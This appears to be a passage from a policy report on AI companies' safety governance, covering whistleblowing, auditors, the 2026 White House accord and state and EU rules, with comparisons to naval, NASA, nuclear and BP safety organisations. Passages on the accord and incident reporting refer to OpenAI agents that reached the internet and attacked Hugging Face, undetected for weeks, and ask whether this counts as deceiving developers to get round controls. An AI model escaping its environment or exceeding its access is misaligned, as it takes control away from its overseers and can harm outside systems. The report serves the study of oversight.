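Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause threatening to do so and that he was embarrassed by it. The news site Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried his signature. Executives sometimes sign papers without reading every page, so this does not prove that he knew. OpenAI released most former employees from the ban on criticising the company. It may well never have taken anyone's shares, but the threat alone could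 keep people quiet, and nobody can know how many warnings former employees withheld.

The dispute spread beyond OpenAI in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to give staff an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from contacting federal authorities. That month, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms against anyone raising a safety concern. It later promised in its framework not to impose such bans where they could stop people from speaking publicly about safety.

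Better exit terms did not settle how much current employees may tell outsiders. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 were accused of mishandling sensitive information, and they said their job had included working with outside experts. They could not have learned from an anonymous hotline which conversations were allowed.

### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Most outside checks on AI companies have dealt with narrow technical questions. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have tested particular models, and other firms certify computer security. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders were checking how companies governed themselves or whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

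Two companies had promised something broader. G42 committed to an external audit of compliance every year. Anthropic's framework at the time committed it to a review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore have confirmed that the right people signed a report on Heron without assessing the report's quality. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

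The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, may bring in many more auditors. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. The companies committed to setting up internal controls on their models, having an internal team monitor safety, hiring an external auditor, and having an independent board committee review whether they are keeping to the accord.

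The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on 3 December the companies agreed a timetable with the government's AI task force.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
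| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in force, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment in "critical areas" and stop the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. That is a reasonable starting point after the attack on Hugging Face. But the companies and the government had not fully defined the critical areas, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

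A company could meet the December deadlines without changing much, by renaming an existing safety team and hiring an auditor for a small job with no completion date. Under the White House statement, the internal team and the external auditor have the same task, to "monitor model safety". If auditors monitor models alongside the company's staff, somebody else will have to check whether the monitoring works.

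*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as to press ahead, project optimism and let companies police themselves. That fairly describes a voluntary agreement, but the government has since put some pressure on the companies. In October its task force told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was also considering making the accord binding.

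The auditors' contracts will be more informative than the announcements. A useful contract would let the auditor interview staff and read incident records, and would require the findings to go to the board committee before managers could edit them. It would also protect the auditor from dismissal over an unfavourable report. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, so it would leave gaps even if all six signatories kept every promise.

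### What state and European rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance and how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not require an independent audit or specify who inside the company should be responsible for what.

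SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, send the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors every quarter. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board fit this last requirement. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A product engineer who happens to find a problem may have to rely on California's more general whistleblower protections.

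New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no earlier state law required.

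The safety chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code comes closest to requiring the internal audit function that Schuett proposed. Companies that sign it must assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to check whether their risk management is adequate and report the results to the board or a similar body. Gomez and colleagues explain that companies can decide how to organise this work and whether to hire outsiders for it. Under the code, signs of a healthy risk culture include reminding staff each year about whistleblower protection and not punishing those who go to the authorities. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

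European deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that discovers an incident late can still report it on time. OpenAI would have met even a two-day deadline after the attack on Hugging Face, although its agents had first reached the internet weeks earlier. Deadlines can stop a company from hiding a known incident, but an auditor would have to find out why the company took so long to discover it.

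California's rule might not have covered the attack. As enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents injured nobody, so whether the rule applied might have depended on whether lawyers described their behaviour as deception.

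Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including violations of the company's own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, and the largest developers earn far more. Fining companies for violating their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework in August 2025. SB 53 was not yet law, so the fines can't fully explain the change, but a lawyer worried about fines would probably recommend the same edit.

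### How independent raters score governance

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, and each of these four groups counted for a quarter of the total. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. The governance criteria covered who makes decisions and who challenges them, as well as auditing, board oversight, risk culture and openness. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

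Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The table lists the scores for nine of the companies, ordered by governance score.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Examples from the governance assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | Has an executive risk officer; no board risk committee |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Has a management committee for AI risk |
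| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | Strong advisory group and board committee; no internal audit |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Names the executives who own risks |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | Promises regular safety drills; no internal audit |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Reports dangerous results to senior managers; no internal audit |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | Protects whistleblowers; no regular risk reports to the board |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | Clear rules for release decisions; no internal audit |
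| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | Does not name the bodies that make decisions |

A company that copied the group's best governance practices would have scored 75%, while the median score was 20%. The gap was smaller for the other three sets of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies have not adopted governance methods that other industries worked out long ago, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. That is plausible, since a company can create a board committee without a scientific breakthrough. But some of the best promises came from companies with less advanced models, which may have made them because they did not expect to have to keep them soon.

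SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which the study later ranked second on governance. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score so that readers can check them. An assessor who helped write a framework might still find it easier to see what each clause was meant to do.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. Independent experts review public documents, test results and companies' survey answers, then give each company letter grades in six areas, including governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received an overall C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers a D or D−.

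The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit promises. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, also considered research and other safety practices, and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The choice of evidence also affected OpenAI's ratings on whistleblowing. OpenAI scored only 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute had credited OpenAI in 2025 as the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, a separate document.

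### Why ratings measure documents better than behaviour

Outsiders can read a company's safety framework, but they can't observe managers deciding whether to follow it. Stelling and colleagues assessed only frameworks, partly because companies publish very different amounts of other material, and including it would have favoured those that publish the most. They acknowledge that a careful company with a brief framework could score below a careless one with a detailed framework.

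Governance scores seem to reflect what companies write down more than what they do. xAI scored higher than Google DeepMind on governance, although Olson estimated in March 2026 that xAI had only two or three full-time safety staff. xAI had also released Grok 4 without publishing the test results that its framework promised. Google DeepMind lost points after it replaced the names of three councils with the words "appropriate governance function". This change gave outsiders less useful information, but the councils may have kept meeting as before.

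OpenAI scored 90% for both its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee. Both were real bodies with written duties, but there is no sign that either took part in the decision to restart OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026. A rater could see that the Safety Advisory Group existed, but not whether anyone would think to call it when an internal service failed.

Scores also go out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which still included the promise to pause. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams and announced new rules. The scores rate the companies' written promises in 2025, so a company could raise its score fastest by improving the wording of its policy.

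Surveys help a little, but companies choose which questions to answer. Investigators with legal powers can learn more. If California's attorney general suspected a company of breaking its own framework, state lawyers could demand internal messages and question employees under oath. They would probably do so only after something had gone wrong, whereas an internal auditor could ask for the same messages without waiting for a problem.

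## How have nuclear, naval and space organisations kept safety staff independent?

AI companies' safety organisations are only a few years old, but the US Navy, NASA and the American nuclear power industry have managed dangerous technology for decades. The Navy gives one long-serving director control over everything to do with its reactors. It divides authority over protecting submarines from flooding among three offices, any of which can keep a submarine in port. NASA lost two space shuttles while its safety staff depended on money from the programmes they reviewed. The companies that run nuclear power stations pay a shared institute to inspect every station.

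| Organisation | Who pays the safety staff | Who can overrule them | How dissent travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | The Navy and the Department of Energy, through the programme's own budget | The director | Staff put both sides to the director |
| SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme | The Navy's engineering command | The command's head or an assistant secretary of the Navy | Up separate chains of command |
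| NASA before 2003 | Mostly the programmes under review | Programme managers | By appeal to a field centre or headquarters |
| NASA's later technical authority | Budgets outside the programmes | NASA's administrator | By formal appeal, up to the administrator |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The power companies | No single company, though a company can ignore its advice | Privately to a company's chief executive, then to other chief executives |

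### Naval Reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 to develop nuclear propulsion for warships, and ran it for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order preserving the powers Rickover had built up, and Congress later put them into law. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, Rickover's third successor, Admiral Frank Bowman, told Congress that the director of Naval Reactors is a four-star admiral who also holds a senior post in the Department of Energy and serves for eight years (*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, 2003). NASA (2003), comparing its own methods with the Navy's, called the eight-year term the longest fixed term in the US military. The director can go straight to the secretary of the Navy about nuclear matters, and has the same access to the secretary of energy under the U.S. Code (*50 USC 2406*).

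Naval Reactors (2025) lists the director's responsibilities, which run from research and design to the disposal of old reactors and include choosing and training reactor operators. Bowman personally interviewed every officer who applied. The director must also personally approve the first start-up of every new reactor. Many engineers spend their whole careers in the programme, and the senior managers who reported to Bowman had been there for more than 25 years on average. Someone who designs a component may be in charge of it years later, when it is in service, and so has a good reason not to leave problems for a successor.

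Bowman told Congress that safety was not the job of "a segregated safety department". Only a small section of the roughly 380 people at headquarters works full time on reactor safety analysis. It keeps the records of past problems, maintains the computer models and checks that engineers have not started to treat a danger as normal. Everyone else is supposed to treat safety as part of the job. When a problem comes up, engineers work out which solutions are technically acceptable before they compare cost and schedule. If they need more time or money, they ask for it. The companies that run the programme's laboratories get their costs plus a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they earn nothing extra by finishing early.

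The director of Naval Reactors hears about problems through many channels. About 50 people reported directly to Bowman when he was director. The heads of field offices write to the director every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear-powered ships write every quarter, or every month during maintenance. If engineers disagree, the staff present both sides to the director before he decides. If nobody disagrees, managers have to look for objections themselves. Reactor tests on a new submarine need the unanimous agreement of a group drawn from the shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and the local Naval Reactors office. A representative of any of the four can stop a test that looks unsafe.

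It is debatable whether Naval Reactors counts as independent. The board that investigated the Columbia accident cited it as a model of technical authority kept separate from programme management. NASA's comparison team thought its structure was closer to the Space Shuttle Program's than to that of SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, because its project officers and technical specialists all report to the same director. Both descriptions are fair, since Naval Reactors is independent of the captains who use its reactors and the shipyards that install them, but nobody inside it is independent of the director. The director's eight-year term would protect a careless director as well as a careful one. The main outside check is the review of new designs by the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee.

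Naval Reactors has never had a reactor accident in more than 7,500 reactor-years of operation and 171 million miles travelled, according to a recent U.S. Navy count. This record covers only reactors, so it excludes the loss of the nuclear submarine Thresher, which the reactor did not cause. The technology also helps explain the record. NASA's team noted that naval reactors have large safety margins and give crews a long time to respond, whereas a fault on a shuttle could become catastrophic much faster. But the engineers who chose those cautious designs worked for an organisation that let them put safety ahead of cost, so the effects of the design and the organisation can't be entirely separated.

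### Thresher and the creation of SUBSAFE

The submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators never established the exact cause. According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), the most likely sequence began when a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

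The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the kind that probably failed. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel, and found 14% below standard. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 faulty joints.

The Navy set up SUBSAFE less than two months after the accident. The programme covers only keeping seawater out of submarines and making sure they can surface if it gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors. At the Navy's engineering command, SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. Programme managers build or maintain the submarines and are responsible for cost and schedule. The technical authority, an engineering office outside their control, sets the requirements and decides on exceptions to them. The Submarine Safety and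 Quality Assurance Office audits the work. Within the technical authority, named specialists called warrant holders are personally accountable for their decisions.

Suppose that a shipyard repairs a valve that keeps seawater out of a submarine, then cannot find the record of the pressure test. SUBSAFE certifies submarines on "objective quality evidence", such as signed records of materials, work and tests, so the repair can't be certified without that record, even if the valve is sound. The programme manager, whose schedule is slipping, cannot waive the test. She can repeat it or ask the technical authority for an exception. If the submarine is already in service, the authority's engineers might let it sail with a depth limit until the crew or a shipyard has dealt with the valve.

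Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office present. Each of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem, and the official must hear any dissenting opinions before signing. If the offices disagree, the dispute goes to the head of the engineering command or, for a new submarine, to an assistant secretary of the Navy. NASA's team found that most disputes never reached that level.

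The safety office does, however, belong to the same directorate as the managers of submarines already in service, so the auditors of those vessels share a superior with the people they audit. The auditors' main protection is their role in certification. In an earlier report on the submarine programme, NASA (2002) explained SUBSAFE's relative immunity to budget pressure with the phrase "no certification, no submarine". A programme manager who underfunded the auditors would delay her own vessel.

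The audits are demanding. Auditors might pick one valve and ask who installed it, who inspected the work, whether both people had the right training and where the metal came from. They also audit the shipyards and the engineering command's own headquarters to check that the procedures work and that people follow them.

### How good is SUBSAFE's record?

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost only one, Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification. Scorpion was not certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented.

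This comparison makes SUBSAFE look better than the evidence justifies, because the earlier period includes the much cruder submarines of the First World War. Between 1945 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines. Cochino sank after battery explosions and Stickleback after a collision, so only Thresher was lost to the kind of failure that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. At that rate, the Navy might have expected about two such losses in the next 40 years. Losing none is encouraging, but luck could be part of the reason, and designs and training also improved over that period.

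SUBSAFE's history shows that a clean record can hide safety problems. No certified submarine had sunk by the mid-1980s, but audits and a series of faulty components led the Navy's chief engineer to order a review. The reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy had set up the separate safety office only in September 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began.

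SUBSAFE's design also did not protect it from Navy-wide cuts. By 1998 the engineering command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It hired more than 1,000, for a net gain of 300, but Sullivan was still worried in 2003 about having enough people to support and check the work. An independent technical authority needs engineers who know as much as the people asking for exceptions, and those engineers are expensive to keep when the Navy is building few submarines.

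### Challenger and NASA's silent safety staff

NASA has had safety offices at its headquarters and field centres since 1967, when Congress demanded them after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground. The offices got their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Congress also created an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which could advise NASA but not stop a flight.

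The shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued by telephone against launching in the cold, but managers at Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center went ahead. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call, and that the team that made the key decisions during the countdown did not include one either. The commissioners noticed only after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

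Marshall's quality staff reported to the official who developed the hardware, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986) account of the commission's findings. Marshall sent only one copy of its monthly list of unsolved problems to the shuttle programme's headquarters in Houston, and that copy went to an engineer in an unrelated division. The Thiokol engineers had objected clearly, but they needed someone with the standing to take their objection past the managers who wanted to launch. The safety staff might have done that if they had been on the call.

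The commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA, enough staff of its own and independence from the programmes. NASA created a headquarters office in July 1986, but abolished the post of chief engineer at the same time. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the new office never got the authority the commission had wanted. Congress's audit office found in 1990 that safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the activities they were meant to check. It recommended central funding, which NASA had not introduced by 2003.

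The problem grew worse in the 1990s. NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40%, as Warwick reported in Flight International. It also handed much of the inspection work to a contractor, which left it less able to judge the quality of that work. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel approved the new contract in 1996, which shows that outside reviewers with no programme to protect can also be wrong. By 1999 another review team had warned that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, which would have let it stop any flight.

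### Columbia and the case for a technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures of the damage, but managers decided they did not need any. The investigation board found that programme leaders had treated the impact as a maintenance problem long before anyone analysed it. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one. The team had the right experts, but its remit was vague and it had little direct contact with the managers running the mission.

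Safety officers were present this time, but mostly silent. The board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, gave a reason at a Senate hearing that May, recorded in SpaceRef's *Transcript (Part 4)* (2003). He said the safety organisation sat right beside the person making the decision, but there was nothing behind it. A safety officer without engineers, laboratories or money has to rely on the programme's own analysis, and so may have nothing to add in meetings.

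NASA's comparison with the Navy described NASA's arrangements more favourably. Safety staff paid by the shuttle programme also reported to separately funded directors at the field centres, and headquarters paid for some independent assessments. The engineering and safety directors had no veto, but either could appeal to the head of a centre if the programme manager rejected their advice. NASA also had an anonymous reporting system. Despite these formal routes for dissent, the engineers did not get the pictures they had asked for.

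The board wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, so a programme could no longer reclassify a recurring danger as routine maintenance. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick. A separate safety organisation would oversee safety work at every level.

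The board gave this power to engineers because an official who decides whether to accept a cracked part has to understand it. Someone who only audits paperwork could refuse every exception, or approve whatever the programme recommended. Besides the two Navy programmes, the board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre whose engineers independently check the US Air Force's rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The checks probably helped, but they can't explain the whole gap, because the commercial launches used different rockets and served different customers.

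### What NASA built

The board required a detailed plan for the new authority before shuttles flew again, and annual reports to Congress afterwards. At a hearing in October 2003, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, said that NASA's first ideas for reorganising itself fell "significantly short of the mark", SpaceNews reported. He also pointed out in his *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges* that earlier inquiries had made similar recommendations.

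NASA had just been through a dispute about whether it was safe to send a new crew to the International Space Station. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, Gehman did not want to depend on managers stepping in at the last moment a year or 18 months later, when memories of the accident had faded and cost and schedule pressures had returned.

NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, at its Langley centre in Virginia. Its engineers investigate difficult technical problems for any part of the agency, with money from outside the programmes they examine. An employee who thinks a programme has got something wrong can ask the Engineering and Safety Center to look at it. The center gives safety officers some of the expertise that Gehman had found missing, but it can only advise and cannot stop a flight.

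NASA set up the technical authority in 2005 and at first copied the Navy closely, putting its chief engineer in charge and appointing warrant holders for particular systems. Within about a year, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, gave the authority instead to engineering and safety managers in NASA's existing departments, mostly at the field centres, and paid them from budgets outside the programmes. A separate authority covered astronauts' health. The new arrangement was less independent than the board's proposal, since the heads of the centres also want the large programmes that employ their staff. But the engineers stayed closer to the hardware and kept the power to refuse exceptions. If a programme manager disagreed with them, either side could appeal, as far as the administrator.

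Griffin soon had to settle such a dispute himself. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared the shuttle Discovery "no go" because they feared more foam would break off its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the shuttle, since the crew could wait on the space station for a rescue if the foam did serious damage. The two men accepted his decision and did not take their objections further. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

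Discovery's safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right. But unlike in the dispute before Challenger's last flight, senior officials put their objections in writing, and the head of the agency heard them and took responsibility for the decision. Under the "three keys" proposal of 2002, Discovery could not have flown without the agreement of an independent safety body. NASA's later system could guarantee that an objection reached the head of the agency, but he could still overrule it.

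Outside assessments of the reforms were mixed. In 2005 a task group that monitored NASA's return to flight judged that the agency had met the board's requirement on organisation, which was only to produce a plan. The group also found that NASA had not fully met three of the technical requirements, including one about stopping the tank from shedding foam. When the shuttle flew again that July, a large piece of foam broke off and narrowly missed it.

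The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia, all without losing a crew, before NASA retired it in 2011. Those are too few flights to show that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and even if the risk had stayed the same, it would have had about a two in three chance of completing the next 22 safely.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. Every company that runs a nuclear power station in the United States belongs to INPO, which pays its staff from members' fees. Its inspectors therefore depend on the industry as a whole for their salaries, but not on the station they are inspecting.

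About every two years, INPO sends a team to each station, including experienced staff on loan from other companies. The team watches operators at work, interviews managers and looks for weaknesses in maintenance and training. INPO then grades the station from 1 (best) to 5. The loaned staff are hard to fool because they have run similar equipment, and they take ideas back to their own stations.

INPO keeps its reports and grades confidential, but it tells the chief executives of the other companies how each station has done. An executive whose station gets a poor grade has to face peers who know about it. Claims Journal (2010) credited INPO's success to top executives' involvement and to its harsh but private inspections. Michael Morris, the chairman of a company that owned a nuclear station, called chief executives' involvement "the key to the success of INPO".

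Nuclear power companies care how well other companies run their stations because an accident at one could turn the public and the government against all of them. They would also have to help pay for it, since US law makes reactor owners contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. Most power companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could help one another without losing customers.

The companies also face pressure from their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's findings when it sets premiums. Devanney, a nuclear power advocate and harsh critic of the official regulator, writes that a station outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership voluntary only in theory.

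The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as self-regulation, in which the industry oversees INPO but has given it enough authority to press individual members to change. Only the regulator, not INPO, can order a plant to shut down. The regulator keeps its own inspectors at every plant, and workers can take concerns to them without going through managers. As GAO explains, it also gives managers incentives to report problems and fix them promptly. The regulator and INPO jointly prepared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which they published in May 2026.

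The Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depends on the regulator. INPO had criticised the station repeatedly in the 1980s, with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's directors, calling management's recovery plans inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left. Pressure from other chief executives had failed for years and worked only once the station was closed and losing money.

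No American power reactor has melted down since INPO was founded. Reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Jeff Place of INPO gave most of the credit to the companies' staff in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Stricter regulation after the accident must also have helped. Running time is an imperfect measure of safety, because a company can raise it for a while by putting off repairs.

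At the Davis-Besse station in Ohio, managers postponed a thorough inspection of the reactor's lid while acid leaked onto it. In March 2002 workers found that the acid had eaten a hole through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. Neither INPO's visiting teams nor the regulator's resident inspectors had caught the damage.

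## How has commercial pressure weakened safety functions in oil, aviation and banking?

BP, Boeing and the British bank HBOS all kept safety or risk staff, but those staff lost influence to managers who had costs to cut, aircraft to deliver or loans to sell. BP is the best documented case because, after two disasters five years apart, federal investigators examined how it organised safety. Studies of large banks suggest that those with strong risk officers have lower risk, but the studies can't establish that the officers were the cause.

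### How safety staff lost influence at Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, near Houston, killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. Operators were restarting a processing unit and had pumped far too much liquid into a tower. The liquid stood 158 feet high, but the control room's display showed about 8 feet. Fuel shot out of a vent stack, and a truck idling nearby probably ignited it. Most of the people killed or injured did not need to be near the unit during the restart.

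The refinery had belonged to the oil company Amoco, which merged with BP in the late 1990s. Amoco had run safety centrally under a senior vice-president, with a group for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks rather than personal accidents such as falls. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP dismantled this structure after the merger, splitting process safety work among different parts of the company and replacing the central organisation with voluntary committees. This saved money, but process safety staff no longer reported to the executives in charge of refining. At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators had to oversee the 1,500 to 2,000 changes that the refinery made to its plant each year.

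BP was also cutting budgets. In 1999 its chief executive told business units to reduce their cash costs by at least 25% within three years. One refinery head thought this was unsafe after a decade of cuts and refused to make the full reduction. Texas City came close to the target by cutting inspection and maintenance staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. In late 2004 headquarters asked for another 25% cut. The refinery's head objected and got less than half of it reversed.

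BP managers at every level judged safety mainly by the injury rate. That rate counts a worker's slip on a staircase but not a large leak of flammable liquid that injures nobody, and the official rate excludes deaths. In the Texas City refinery's bonus scheme, cost counted for 50% and safety, measured only by the injury rate, for 10%. Three people died at the refinery in 2004, but it reported its best ever injury rate and BP raised its bonuses. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 to 607 a year.

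In 2002 the refinery's staff completed 95% of the process safety tasks that earlier audits and investigations had assigned to them. BP stopped counting this completion rate towards bonuses in 2003, and by 2004 it had dropped to 79%. The process safety manager linked the drop to the bonus change. Budget cuts and breakdowns could also explain some of it, but the timing fits his explanation well.

Safety staff at BP's Texas City refinery raised concerns before the explosion there in March 2005. In August 2004 the process safety manager told the refinery's leaders that the site accounted for more than 90% of the money BP's refineries had lost to process accidents that year. Consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers told them that managers were "too worried about seat belts". The refinery's safety plan of 15 March, eight days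 before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

The head of the Texas City refinery accepted the consultants' findings. BP had raised maintenance spending by a third in two years, although much of the increase went on breakdowns. Executives had considered intervening at the refinery but decided against it because injury rates were improving. Their information about its problems was also poor, because staff at each level combined reports from several sites before passing them up. The 2004 report to the chief executive described real advances in safety and did not mention the three deaths.

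### The Baker panel

At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP appointed an outside panel to examine all five of its US refineries. Former US secretary of state James Baker chaired the panel, and its members included Admiral Bowman, a former director of Naval Reactors.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its plants were under control. Many employees worked on process safety, but the refining business had no senior leader dedicated to it. Auditors mostly checked whether sites had the management systems the law required, and often reported the same faults again because nobody had fixed the cause. Headquarters had also overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, which shows that a company can weaken its safety work by adding programmes as well as by cutting them.

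The panel found too little evidence to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects. This conclusion is milder than the Chemical Safety Board's, which blamed cost-cutting directly, but BP had told the panel not to assign blame. The panel also found large differences within the company. Staff at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington state trusted their managers and spoke openly, though they worked for the same executives as staff at Texas City. Local managers could evidently resist some of the pressure from headquarters.

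The panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) recommended that regulators make companies assess the safety effects of mergers, reorganisations, redundancies and budget cuts, just as refineries already had to review the hazards before altering a pipe or valve.

### Deepwater Horizon

BP made progress in its refineries. By the end of 2009, the monitor had found nearly all of that year's planned steps complete, but much work remained, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). In October 2009, however, the US workplace safety regulator fined BP a record $87 million for failing to correct hazards after the explosion.

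BP's next disaster happened in a different part of the company. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from the contractor Transocean. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for almost three months.

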